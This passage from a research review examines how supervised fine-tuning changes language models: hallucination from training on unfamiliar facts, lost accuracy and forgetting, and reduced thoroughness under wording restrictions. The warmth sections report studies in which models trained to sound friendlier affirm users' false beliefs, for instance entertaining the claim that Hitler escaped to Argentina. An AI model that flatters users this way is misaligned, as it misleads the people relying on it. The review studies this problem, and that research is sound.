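The researchers also used this method to measure the effect of post-training. Pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than about 10,000 bits. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% after post-training. However, the researchers may have missed a better program for the pretrained model, and the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

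There is still no principled cutoff between short and long programs. The measure also covers only one task at a time, so a program that teaches a model mathematics would count as equally short even if it erased the model's knowledge of geography. The effect of fine-tuning on existing knowledge has to be studied separately, and most of the evidence comes from factual questions.

### Copying the style of a more knowledgeable source

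When ChatGPT appeared, many developers tried to match it cheaply by fine-tuning smaller models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this approach with GPT-2 and LLaMA models and up to 150 million tokens of training data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The training had transferred ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

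Accuracy did not follow. These are the scores, in per cent, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The scoring required an exact match, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence could count as wrong. Part of the fall in the second row may be due to a change of format, and part of the rise in the third may come from learning to answer in a few words. There is not much sign in either row that the models had absorbed ChatGPT's knowledge, whereas scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

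More recent work trains small models to imitate a stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, which can raise their accuracy. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked the individual reasoning steps of a medical model trained this way. The model chose the right answer more often, but an automated judge found more factual errors in its reasoning. The error rate rose by 15.6 to 20.4 percentage points for most kinds of step, and by more for steps that compared possible diagnoses. A doctor who relied on the model's explanations would therefore be worse off, even though its final answers had improved.

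One possible cause is that the smaller model cannot use the steps it copies. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing this by giving the smaller model the beginning of a correct solution and counting how often the model can finish it. The smaller model may be unable to continue a solution even if it is correct and comes from a stronger model.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, found a similar problem in ordinary assistant training. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on LIMA's long, expert answers, the model gave equally long answers even on subjects where it had little knowledge, and padded them with hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. A version trained on the same answers, shortened by GPT-4, hallucinated less. Some of the hallucinations came from the training data. When asked about the longest and shortest words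 in English, one model gave an answer that included material from a training example about the longest basketball tournament.

Ghosh and colleagues also concluded that a model trained with LoRA learns only how to open a sentence and which stylistic words to use, while full fine-tuning changes words throughout and degrades the model's knowledge. Human evaluators traced 87% of a sample of hallucinated phrases to related training examples after full fine-tuning, but only 13.9% after LoRA. A model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples was more factual than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000.

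That contrast now seems less certain. They trained both methods at the same learning rate, and *Optimizer-Model Consistency* later found that full fine-tuning preserves other abilities at least as well when it can use a lower rate. They also limited their claims to general-purpose instruction data. The finding about long answers does not depend on this comparison, and it suggests that problems begin when training answers require facts the model lacks.

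### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested that idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model thousands of questions such as "Where is Paris located?", using ten prompts and many samples for each question. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

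The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After the five to ten passes through the data that gave the best results, it had learned few of them, and they had done almost no harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that has learned an even mixture should score about 36%. After 50 passes of training on unknown facts alone, the model could answer only 55.8% of the questions it had previously answered most reliably.

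These experiments are also evidence against the view that fine-tuning teaches only style. When the model was trained on facts it had recalled only some of the time, it scored 43.6% on the test, compared with 40.5% when it was trained on facts it had always recalled. The questions and answers had the same format in both cases, so the choice of facts must have affected how well the model used what it already knew.

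### More data, worse recall

In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on similar questions and reported that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240. They grouped the training facts by how often the base model could already complete them correctly. The table gives Llama-3-8B's percentage accuracy on new questions about the same topics. The last column gives its accuracy after resetting the most-changed 20% of the tuned model's weights to their pretrained values.

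| How often the base model knew the training facts | 240 examples | 1,920 examples | 1,920 examples, 20% of weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 |
| More than 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 |

The headline figure of 14% reflects differences in both dataset size and familiarity, because it compares 1,920 facts that the model never knew with 240 that it knew 25–50% of the time. When familiarity is held constant, the larger dataset lowers performance by about ten points for unknown facts, barely lowers it for half-known ones, and slightly raises it for the best-known ones. These results are consistent with the finding of Gekhman and colleagues that the main danger is a large quantity of unfamiliar material rather than a large quantity of any material.

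To explain the losses, Ye and colleagues first compared the tuned and pretrained models' predictions for the first token of an answer, using questions that the pretrained model answered well. The KL divergence between them fell as the training set grew from 60 examples to 240, then rose again, most steeply when the training facts were unfamiliar. Accuracy on these questions fell as the divergence rose. This is only a correlation, but they also tested the effect of the weight changes directly by restoring weights to their pretrained values. More than 70% of the total change was in fewer than 1% of the weights, and undoing over 90% of the total change improved all five of the models trained on 1,920 examples. Much of the change to the weights was evidently unnecessary or harmful.

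The method has limits as a repair. Restoring 40% of the weights reduced two of the five models to 22% and 7%, and restoring 60% left all five below 2%. The size of a change is therefore a rough guide to whether the model depends on it.

### Why new facts disturb old ones

Training on unknown facts may harm a model by teaching it to guess, because the training rewards confident answers that the model has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation, partly because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. Another possible explanation is that storing new facts overwrites old ones that the network represents in a similar way.

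Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested whether fine-tuning on new facts does harm by teaching a model to guess. They first repeated the earlier result with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on known facts left out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts, but it stayed high when the training data contained only known facts. They then invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". If the harm came from learning to guess, both kinds should cause it. But the realistic names caused forgetting that grew sharply with their number, while a million facts about random codes caused almost none. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as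 Milan.

This is good evidence that interference between similar facts is a main cause, and it led to a remedy. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then continued training with a penalty on the KL divergence from the copy's predictions. The model learned nearly as many new facts as before, but accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points. Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also worked when new facts were not wanted. The model learned to answer the questions but picked up just 1% of the unknown facts, and it still answered 93.1% of the held-out known ones.

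The damage was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, a small Qwen model's recall was 2.6 points below where it started and 7.4 points below the peak across the runs. With the penalty, recall ended 3.1 points above the starting level, and a judge model rated the answers to general instructions slightly higher than after standard SFT. At least in this case, a developer could change how the model answered without making it forget facts.

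### Removing facts the model does not know

Another approach is to change the examples. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, broke the answers in an instruction dataset into separate claims, tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one, and had another model rewrite the answers without the claims it could not. About 79% of the factual claims survived. They then asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the results against Wikipedia:

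| Training answers | Refusals | Claims supported | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Unknown claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

The second model is more reliable when it answers, but it declines half the requests and gives about half as many correct facts. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were for people the ordinary model had made things up about, although on another test the second model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

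Gekhman and colleagues had found the same trade-off when they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. It therefore gave about 36 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 43 before. Such training improves truthfulness by changing when the model answers. Whether that makes the model better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

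## Whether a change of tone leaves the content intact

A developer who fine-tunes an assistant to sound friendlier usually wants the same facts in a different voice. This should be possible if, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, tuning sets the style and pretraining supplies the knowledge. But SFT raises the probability of whole answers, and its loss does not separate style from knowledge, so a model can pick up anything the friendly examples have in common, including a habit of not contradicting people.

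### What an experiment must hold fixed

To find out whether tone can change on its own, an experimenter needs two sets of training answers that make the same claims in different tones. The prompts, the number of training steps and the learning rate should all be the same. The experimenter also has to train a model on the neutral set, because fine-tuning can change accuracy whatever the tone of the examples. If A is accuracy on some test, then

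A(warm) − A(original) = [A(neutral) − A(original)] + [A(warm) − A(neutral)]

The difference between the original and neutral models measures the effect of training on those conversations, and the difference between the neutral and warm models measures the effect of the tone. If the original model scores 80%, the neutral one 74% and the warm one 72%, then six points of the eight-point drop come from the training and two from the tone. Someone who compared only the warm model with the original would wrongly attribute all eight points to warmth.

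The results also depend on the test questions. A warm model might answer plain questions correctly and give wrong answers only when agreeing with the user would be friendly.

### Five models trained to be warmer

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, balanced across factual, creative and technical requests, requests for advice, refusals, and everything else. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers to sound warmer while keeping the meaning and every fact. They then compared a sample of 50 rewritten answers with the originals.

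They fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models on the resulting data: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used a small language model to compute how much more likely a text was after phrases like "My friend said" than after phrases like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes.

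The tests used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and MedQA (medical examinations), and 125 about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. After warmth training, errors rose on every test:

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
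|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

A regression that controlled for the model and the test put the average rise at 7.43 points. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives an example in which a user suggests that Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model said he had died in his Berlin bunker. The warm model replied that many people believe he escaped, and mentioned declassified documents in support.

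Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. To test for sycophancy, which the researchers define as affirming a user's beliefs whether or not they are correct, they had the user state a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The gap was 6.8 points when the user neither stated a wrong answer nor expressed an emotion.

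Warmth training had little effect on scores on two standard tests of ability, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who checked only these measures would have missed most of the damage.

### How "10 to 30 points" relates to the average

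The abstract of the *Nature* paper gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, a range that does not include the average of 7.43. The preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives a breakdown that explains most of the difference. These are the points of accuracy that each model lost over the four tests together:

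| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than 10 points. The figure near 30 is for one model talking to sad users with false beliefs. The loss reached 10 points in just over a third of the preprint's combinations of model and context, and nearly all of those involved Mistral-Small or Qwen. The typical loss was about 7 points, so "10 to 30" describes the worse cases.

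The effect of sadness also varied more across models than its average suggests. Sadness greatly widened the gap for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

The press release replaces percentage points with per cent, saying that the warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". A rise in the error rate from 10% to 17%, for example, is seven percentage points but 70% more mistakes. The average relative increase in the study was 60.3%, so the press release understates the increase.

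### The cold-tone and prompting controls

Ibrahim and colleagues took several steps to separate warmth from other effects of training. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The main control used the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Cold versions of Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, trained on these answers, had error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. They made fewer errors than the warm versions throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. This suggests that training on these conversations was not harmful in itself.

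This control is stronger than it first appears, because GPT-4o made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, according to the preprint. If the first rewriting had dropped or garbled a fact, the cold answers would probably have the same flaw, so corrupted facts are an unlikely cause of the warm models' errors.

However, the cold control also changes tone, which may itself affect accuracy. Cold training raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on plain questions by about 7 points. Conciseness may have helped, and that benefit could hide some general damage from the training. The control also left out Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small, and Mistral-Small was the model that lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

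The warm rewriting may have changed more than tone, because GPT-4o had instructions to validate the user's feelings and offer reassurance. When a user is sad and mistaken, validating the feelings is close to validating the mistake, and a model that learns to do the first could easily start doing the second. This would still be a drawback of warmth as developers usually train it, but it would not prove that the model can't correct users in a friendly way.

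The researchers also excluded refusals from the count on three of the four tests, which is a smaller complication. According to the preprint, Llama-3.1-70B declined 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts before warmth training and 50 afterwards. If the original model was declining questions it would have got wrong, the warm model's extra answers would raise its error rate on that test by up to about four points.

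Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, without changing the weights. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of fine-tuning. In the preprint, prompting Qwen to be warm lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. The same prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points, although training the model to be warm had lowered it, so the effect of warmth on accuracy can vary even within one model.

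### The same kind of conversations with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the neutral model that the earlier study lacked. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and made three training sets. One kept ChatGPT's original answers, one used the earlier study's instructions to make every answer warm, and one varied the tone to suit the subject. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, and a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The changes in score, in percentage points, were:

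| Test | Llama, original answers | Llama, warm | Qwen, original answers | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, original answers | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Training on the original answers lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points across the three models and three tests of factual knowledge (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA), and training on the warm answers lowered them by 5.9. Comparing the warm models only with the untrained ones would have wrongly attributed to warmth a loss that also occurred without it.

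Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training conversations ran over several turns, while the tests asked single questions about facts or reasoning. To check this, they built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from the training portions of ten datasets close to the tests. GPT-4o wrote two versions of the answers, one of which was warm throughout. In the other, answers were direct for mathematics and logic, firm when correcting a user, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

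Both versions did much less damage. With tone varied by subject, GSM8K scores changed by +2 points for Llama, −3 for Qwen and 0 for DeepSeek. With uniform warmth, they changed by −1, −4 and 0. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the average loss was about 2 points with varied tone and under 1 point with uniform warmth. The improvement was just as large when every answer was warm, so it must have come mostly from the new data.

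Varying the tone helped with honesty under pressure. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to, the uniformly warm models scored 23, 9 and 13 points below the originals. The models with varied tone differed from the originals by −8, +20 and −6 points. The test has only 125 prompts, but the varied-tone version scored higher than the uniformly warm one for all three models.

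The small losses with task-matched data are limited evidence that a warmer tone leaves content intact, for two reasons. First, the examples included GSM8K and MedQA training problems, and practice on these could have offset a loss from warmth, although scores also held up on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which were not among the sources. Second, the training changed the models' tone much less, which would be expected to cause smaller losses. On a five-point scale for empathy in replies to mental-health questions, warm training on the large conversation set had raised Llama from 3.47 to 4.28 and DeepSeek's model from 3.55 to 4.49. The task-matched warm set raised them only to 3.61 and 3.64, and lowered Qwen from 3.95 to 3.56. Other measures of empathy did show gains for the warm models.

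### Why the controls point different ways

The cold control suggests that training on these conversations does little harm unless the answers are warm, while the control with the original answers suggests that the training itself does the harm and warmth adds little. Both can be right, because the two studies used different amounts of training and different tests.

Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did, counting repeated passes, and at twice the learning rate. General damage from fine-tuning tends to grow with both. Ibrahim and colleagues' lighter training barely changed GSM8K scores, so there was probably little general damage for a control to detect. Shi and colleagues' training caused a lot of general damage, which could have hidden a modest effect of tone.

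The later tests were also less likely to reveal an effect of tone. Shi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, a format in which most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models had also shown no loss. A model that picks a letter cannot soften a correction. The later sycophancy test described a user and asked the model to choose between opinions, one of which the user held. Llama-3.1-8B sided with the user 96% of the time before any training, so the test had almost no room to show an increase.

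Shi and colleagues tested emotional messages by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to 1,664 questions. On the factual tests, these additions hurt the task-matched warm models only slightly more than the untrained ones. But they did not combine the emotions with a user's false answer to a factual question, the combination that produced some of the largest effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

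Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77% on GSM8K in the warmth study but only 39% in the later one. The later study asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format, with a bare number as the final answer. A warm system prompt alone raised the score to 65%. A score that depends this much on answer format is a poor measure of arithmetic, and the 14-point fall after fine-tuning may largely reflect a new default layout. The 27-point fall in DeepSeek's model could have a similar cause, since training on ordinary ChatGPT answers would make it less likely to reason at length.

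Shi and colleagues' own prompting experiments also suggest that warmth is at least partly responsible for lower accuracy. The warm system prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 74.3% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA and from 55.0% to 42.6% on MedQA. The prompt did not change the model's weights, so a mismatch between training data and tests cannot explain these losses. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores by only about one and two points, respectively.

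On balance, the evidence indicates that a warm tone does reduce accuracy, but by varying amounts and mostly in free conversation with people who are upset or mistaken. The evidence is not enough to attribute all of a warm model's lost accuracy to its tone.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would start with one set of prompts and have the same model rewrite the answers in neutral, warm and cold tones. The neutral version is needed because rewriting can itself tidy an answer or introduce mistakes. Even Shi and colleagues' control does not isolate tone perfectly, because their warm answers were rewritten and the original answers were not. The experimenter would then break all the answers into separate claims and discard any answer whose versions made different claims. A fourth version could be warm but correct the user plainly whenever the user was wrong.

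The experiment would fine-tune the same models on each version of the training data for the same number of steps, at several learning rates and with repeated runs. The models would then answer the same questions in multiple-choice and conversational form, with and without the user expressing sadness or false beliefs. If the warm models did worse than the neutral ones in conversation, tone would be responsible for the difference. If all the fine-tuned models fell equally below the original, the fine-tuning itself would be responsible. If the models trained on warm examples that plainly correct errors stayed both warm and accurate, the problem would be that the usual warm examples leave out such corrections.

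### Losing content without making errors

An answer can be correct and still omit half of what the user needed, so marking answers right or wrong does not measure how much they contain. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found that small restrictions on wording can cause such omissions. They gave models 40 requests, such as to explain how vaccines work, and added a restriction such as no commas, no bullet points, or no use of the word "the". A judge model then saw the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the topic.

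All seven instruction-tuned models gave less thorough answers under the restrictions. The average loss of thoroughness ranged from 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. Greater size did not prevent the loss, which was 34.7% for Llama-3.3-70B and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. An instruction not to use commas shortened Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 685 tokens to 297 on average.

The researchers studied three of the models more closely:

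| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in comprehensiveness, rated by GPT-4o | −17.4% | −25.9% | −48.1% |
| Change in comprehensiveness, rated by people | −17.4% | −27.0% | −46.9% |
| Change in correctness, rated by people | −6.0% | −11.2% | −21.8% |
| Claims kept from the unrestricted answer | 53.9% | 57.4% | 38.2% |
| Length kept when answering directly | 52% | 49% | 13% |
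| Length kept when writing freely, then revising | 91% | 96% | 59% |
| Change in the base model's comprehensiveness, rated by GPT-4o | −11% | −8% | +7% |

The human ratings came from ten people with scientific training who did not know which answers were restricted. They marked the restricted answers down more for missing information than for poor readability or wordiness, so the restriction affected content as well as style. Correctness fell less than comprehensiveness, which suggests that the main problem was omitted information rather than false statements.

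GPT-4o listed the claims in each unrestricted answer and found 49.8% of them overall in the restricted answers. This figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the models sample their answers, and two unrestricted answers to the same question would also make different claims. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues do not report how many claims two such answers share, but one of their results suggests a rough figure. With bullet points banned, Mistral's answers were as long as before and GPT-4o rated them almost as thorough, yet they contained only 59% of the original claims. If about 60% is normal overlap, the restrictions caused Mistral and Llama to lose only a few more claims than resampling would have. Qwen kept only 38%, which would still be a large loss.

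### An opening that leads to a fuller answer

The models could usually write a full answer within the restrictions. When Llama and Mistral answered freely and then revised the answer to obey the rule, they kept more than 90% of the original length. In one case Qwen wrote 402 words about vaccines, only 55 when told to avoid "the", and 323 when it revised its first answer. The revising instruction, unlike the direct one, also told the models to stay comprehensive, which may explain some of the recovery, but the short answers did not reflect a lack of knowledge.

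The researchers conclude that the models plan a short answer from the start. In five tuned models, a linear predictor could estimate an answer's length from the network's internal state before the first token, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.51 and 0.94. Part of this accuracy may come from detecting whether the prompt contains a restriction. Stronger evidence is that the restricted and unrestricted answers diverged within the first three tokens. Llama normally opened with a bold title, but under a restriction it opened with a plain sentence. As in the earlier arithmetic example, a different opening leads to a different kind of answer.

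The kinds of restrictions companies use in practice had similar effects. Telling a model not to open with phrases like "Certainly!" and to start with its first substantive sentence reduced the comprehensiveness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers by 17.6% and Qwen-2.5-7B's by 40.4%. Qwen's answers shrank from 448 words to 113. Asking for a strictly professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 12.6% for Llama and 20.2% for Qwen. A model might reasonably take an instruction to skip the pleasantries as a request to be brief, so not all of the loss is a malfunction. But a developer who asked only for a change of tone would also get less information.

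Base models showed no systematic loss under the same restrictions. Judges preferred the unrestricted answer in 45% to 59% of pairs, compared with 78% to nearly 100% for the tuned versions of the same models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes a model's competence depend on a narrow set of templates. They report compliance only for two tuned models, which followed the restrictions about 95% of the time. Their evidence would be stronger if they also reported it for the base models, since a base model that ignored the ban on commas would show no loss from it.

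These results also do not show that SFT is the cause, because the tuned models are released assistants and any stage of their training could have made them depend on particular openings. One of the seven was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which lost 37.7%. Repeating the test on its intermediate checkpoints could show when the problem appears.

### Scoring answers alone or in pairs

How researchers score answers affects whether they notice such losses. When GPT-4o-mini rated Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, the restrictions seemed to lower quality by 3.5%. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the loss was 23.4%. For the ban on bullet points, the figures were zero and 12.9%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues explain that a short answer can be accurate and clear, so a judge has no reason to mark it down without a fuller answer to compare it with.

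Some of the gap arises because the judge rated different things. The single-answer score averaged four qualities, including clarity, and the judge had instructions to ignore formatting. The paired score specifically measured thoroughness, including examples and structure. Seeing two answers together may also exaggerate the contrast between them. The human ratings suggest that the paired figures are more accurate for comprehensiveness, but people also rated the answers in pairs, so their ratings do not show how a reader would judge the short answer alone.

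The safest approach for studies of tone is to use both kinds of score and count errors separately. The warmth study's judge marked an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer. With that rule, the judge can detect a false statement about Hitler's death, but it would give full marks to a friendly reply that named the right diagnosis and omitted the warning signs.

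## Ability lost on tasks outside the training data

Fine-tuning a model to sound friendlier or to answer medical questions can make it worse at something unrelated, such as writing code. This is called forgetting. It can also affect factual recall, but most of the evidence below concerns broader abilities, including mathematics, programming and following instructions.

Forgetting is different from failing to learn the new task. A model that learned nothing from fine-tuning will disappoint its developer, but it will have forgotten nothing either. Researchers therefore report two numbers:

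gain = accuracy on the new task after training − accuracy before

drop = accuracy on other tasks before training − accuracy after

With a learning rate of zero, both numbers are zero, so a small drop means little unless the gain is large.

A model's benchmark score can also fall because the format of its answers has changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, read individual outputs and found that models trained on code sometimes answered an ordinary question and then went on to write a program, which made the answer hard for the scoring software to extract. Other code models gave a number when the test required the letter of an option. Benchmarks count such replies as wrong even if the model has kept the relevant knowledge.

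### Counting answers one at a time

An average score can hide forgetting. If a model gets 10 questions wrong that it used to get right, and gets 10 others right that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same, but a user who needed one of the lost answers is worse off. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the model's answers to each question before and after training. They count a question as forgotten if the model got it right before and wrong afterwards, and separately count it as gained if the reverse happened.

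On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Two models that guess at random between two options will show 25% forgetting, since the first is right and the second wrong a quarter of the time. To correct for this, the researchers subtract

(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

where a is accuracy before training, b is accuracy after, and k is the number of options. The first factor estimates the share of questions that the model originally got right by guessing, and the second is the chance of a wrong answer later. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and the model forgets 10% of them, the correction is 0.067 × 0.30, or 2 points, which leaves 8. (The paper gives about 6 for this example, which does not match its own formula.)

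The correction is probably too small. A model that knows 73.3% of the answers to a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest would score about 80%. Even if training did not change the model, three quarters of its lucky guesses would be wrong on a second run, which would look like 5 points of forgetting. The formula removes only 1.3 of those points, because it uses the model's average error rate of 20%, while the error rate on guessed questions is 75%. Running the original model twice would give a better baseline.

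### How much models forget at each stage

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. They found less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had suggested:

| Type of training | Forgetting | Gains on questions the model had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining of a base model on code or mathematics | Low to moderate | Low |
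| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but higher for culture and general knowledge | Moderate to high, mainly in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Varies | Varies |

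Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging the weights from before and after training, which developers sometimes do to recover lost abilities, did not reliably help. Many of the gains probably came from better use of existing knowledge, since it is hard to get answers from base models with a plain prompt.

These results tell us more about common practice than about the effect of SFT alone. The researchers grouped SFT and reinforcement learning together for reasoning training, and most of the models were finished releases, whose developers had good reason to discard versions that forgot too much. The breadth of the data may also matter. Among the models trained on large reasoning datasets, the OpenThinker models, trained on a mixture of subjects, forgot a low to moderate amount, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on code, forgot a lot and gained little.

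Losses can be much larger when researchers train a model on a single narrow task. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained instruction-tuned models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, along with competition mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. The table gives gains and drops in percentage points:

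| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | RL gain | RL drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
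| Qwen-2.5-7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Llama also got worse at ordinary conversation. Before training on arithmetic puzzles, its answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses. Its win rate fell to zero after SFT on the puzzles, but was 42.0% after RL on the same puzzles. The SFT model had probably started to respond to every request as if it were a puzzle, since two passes through 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have erased all its conversational ability.

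### Whether a lower learning rate prevents the loss

Losses like these may result from training too aggressively. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three small models on about 10,000 worked medical calculations, such as computing a patient's risk score from a short note. They measured general ability as the average score on instruction following, school mathematics and programming. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ had these effects on accuracy, in per cent:

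| Model | Medical, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, low rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
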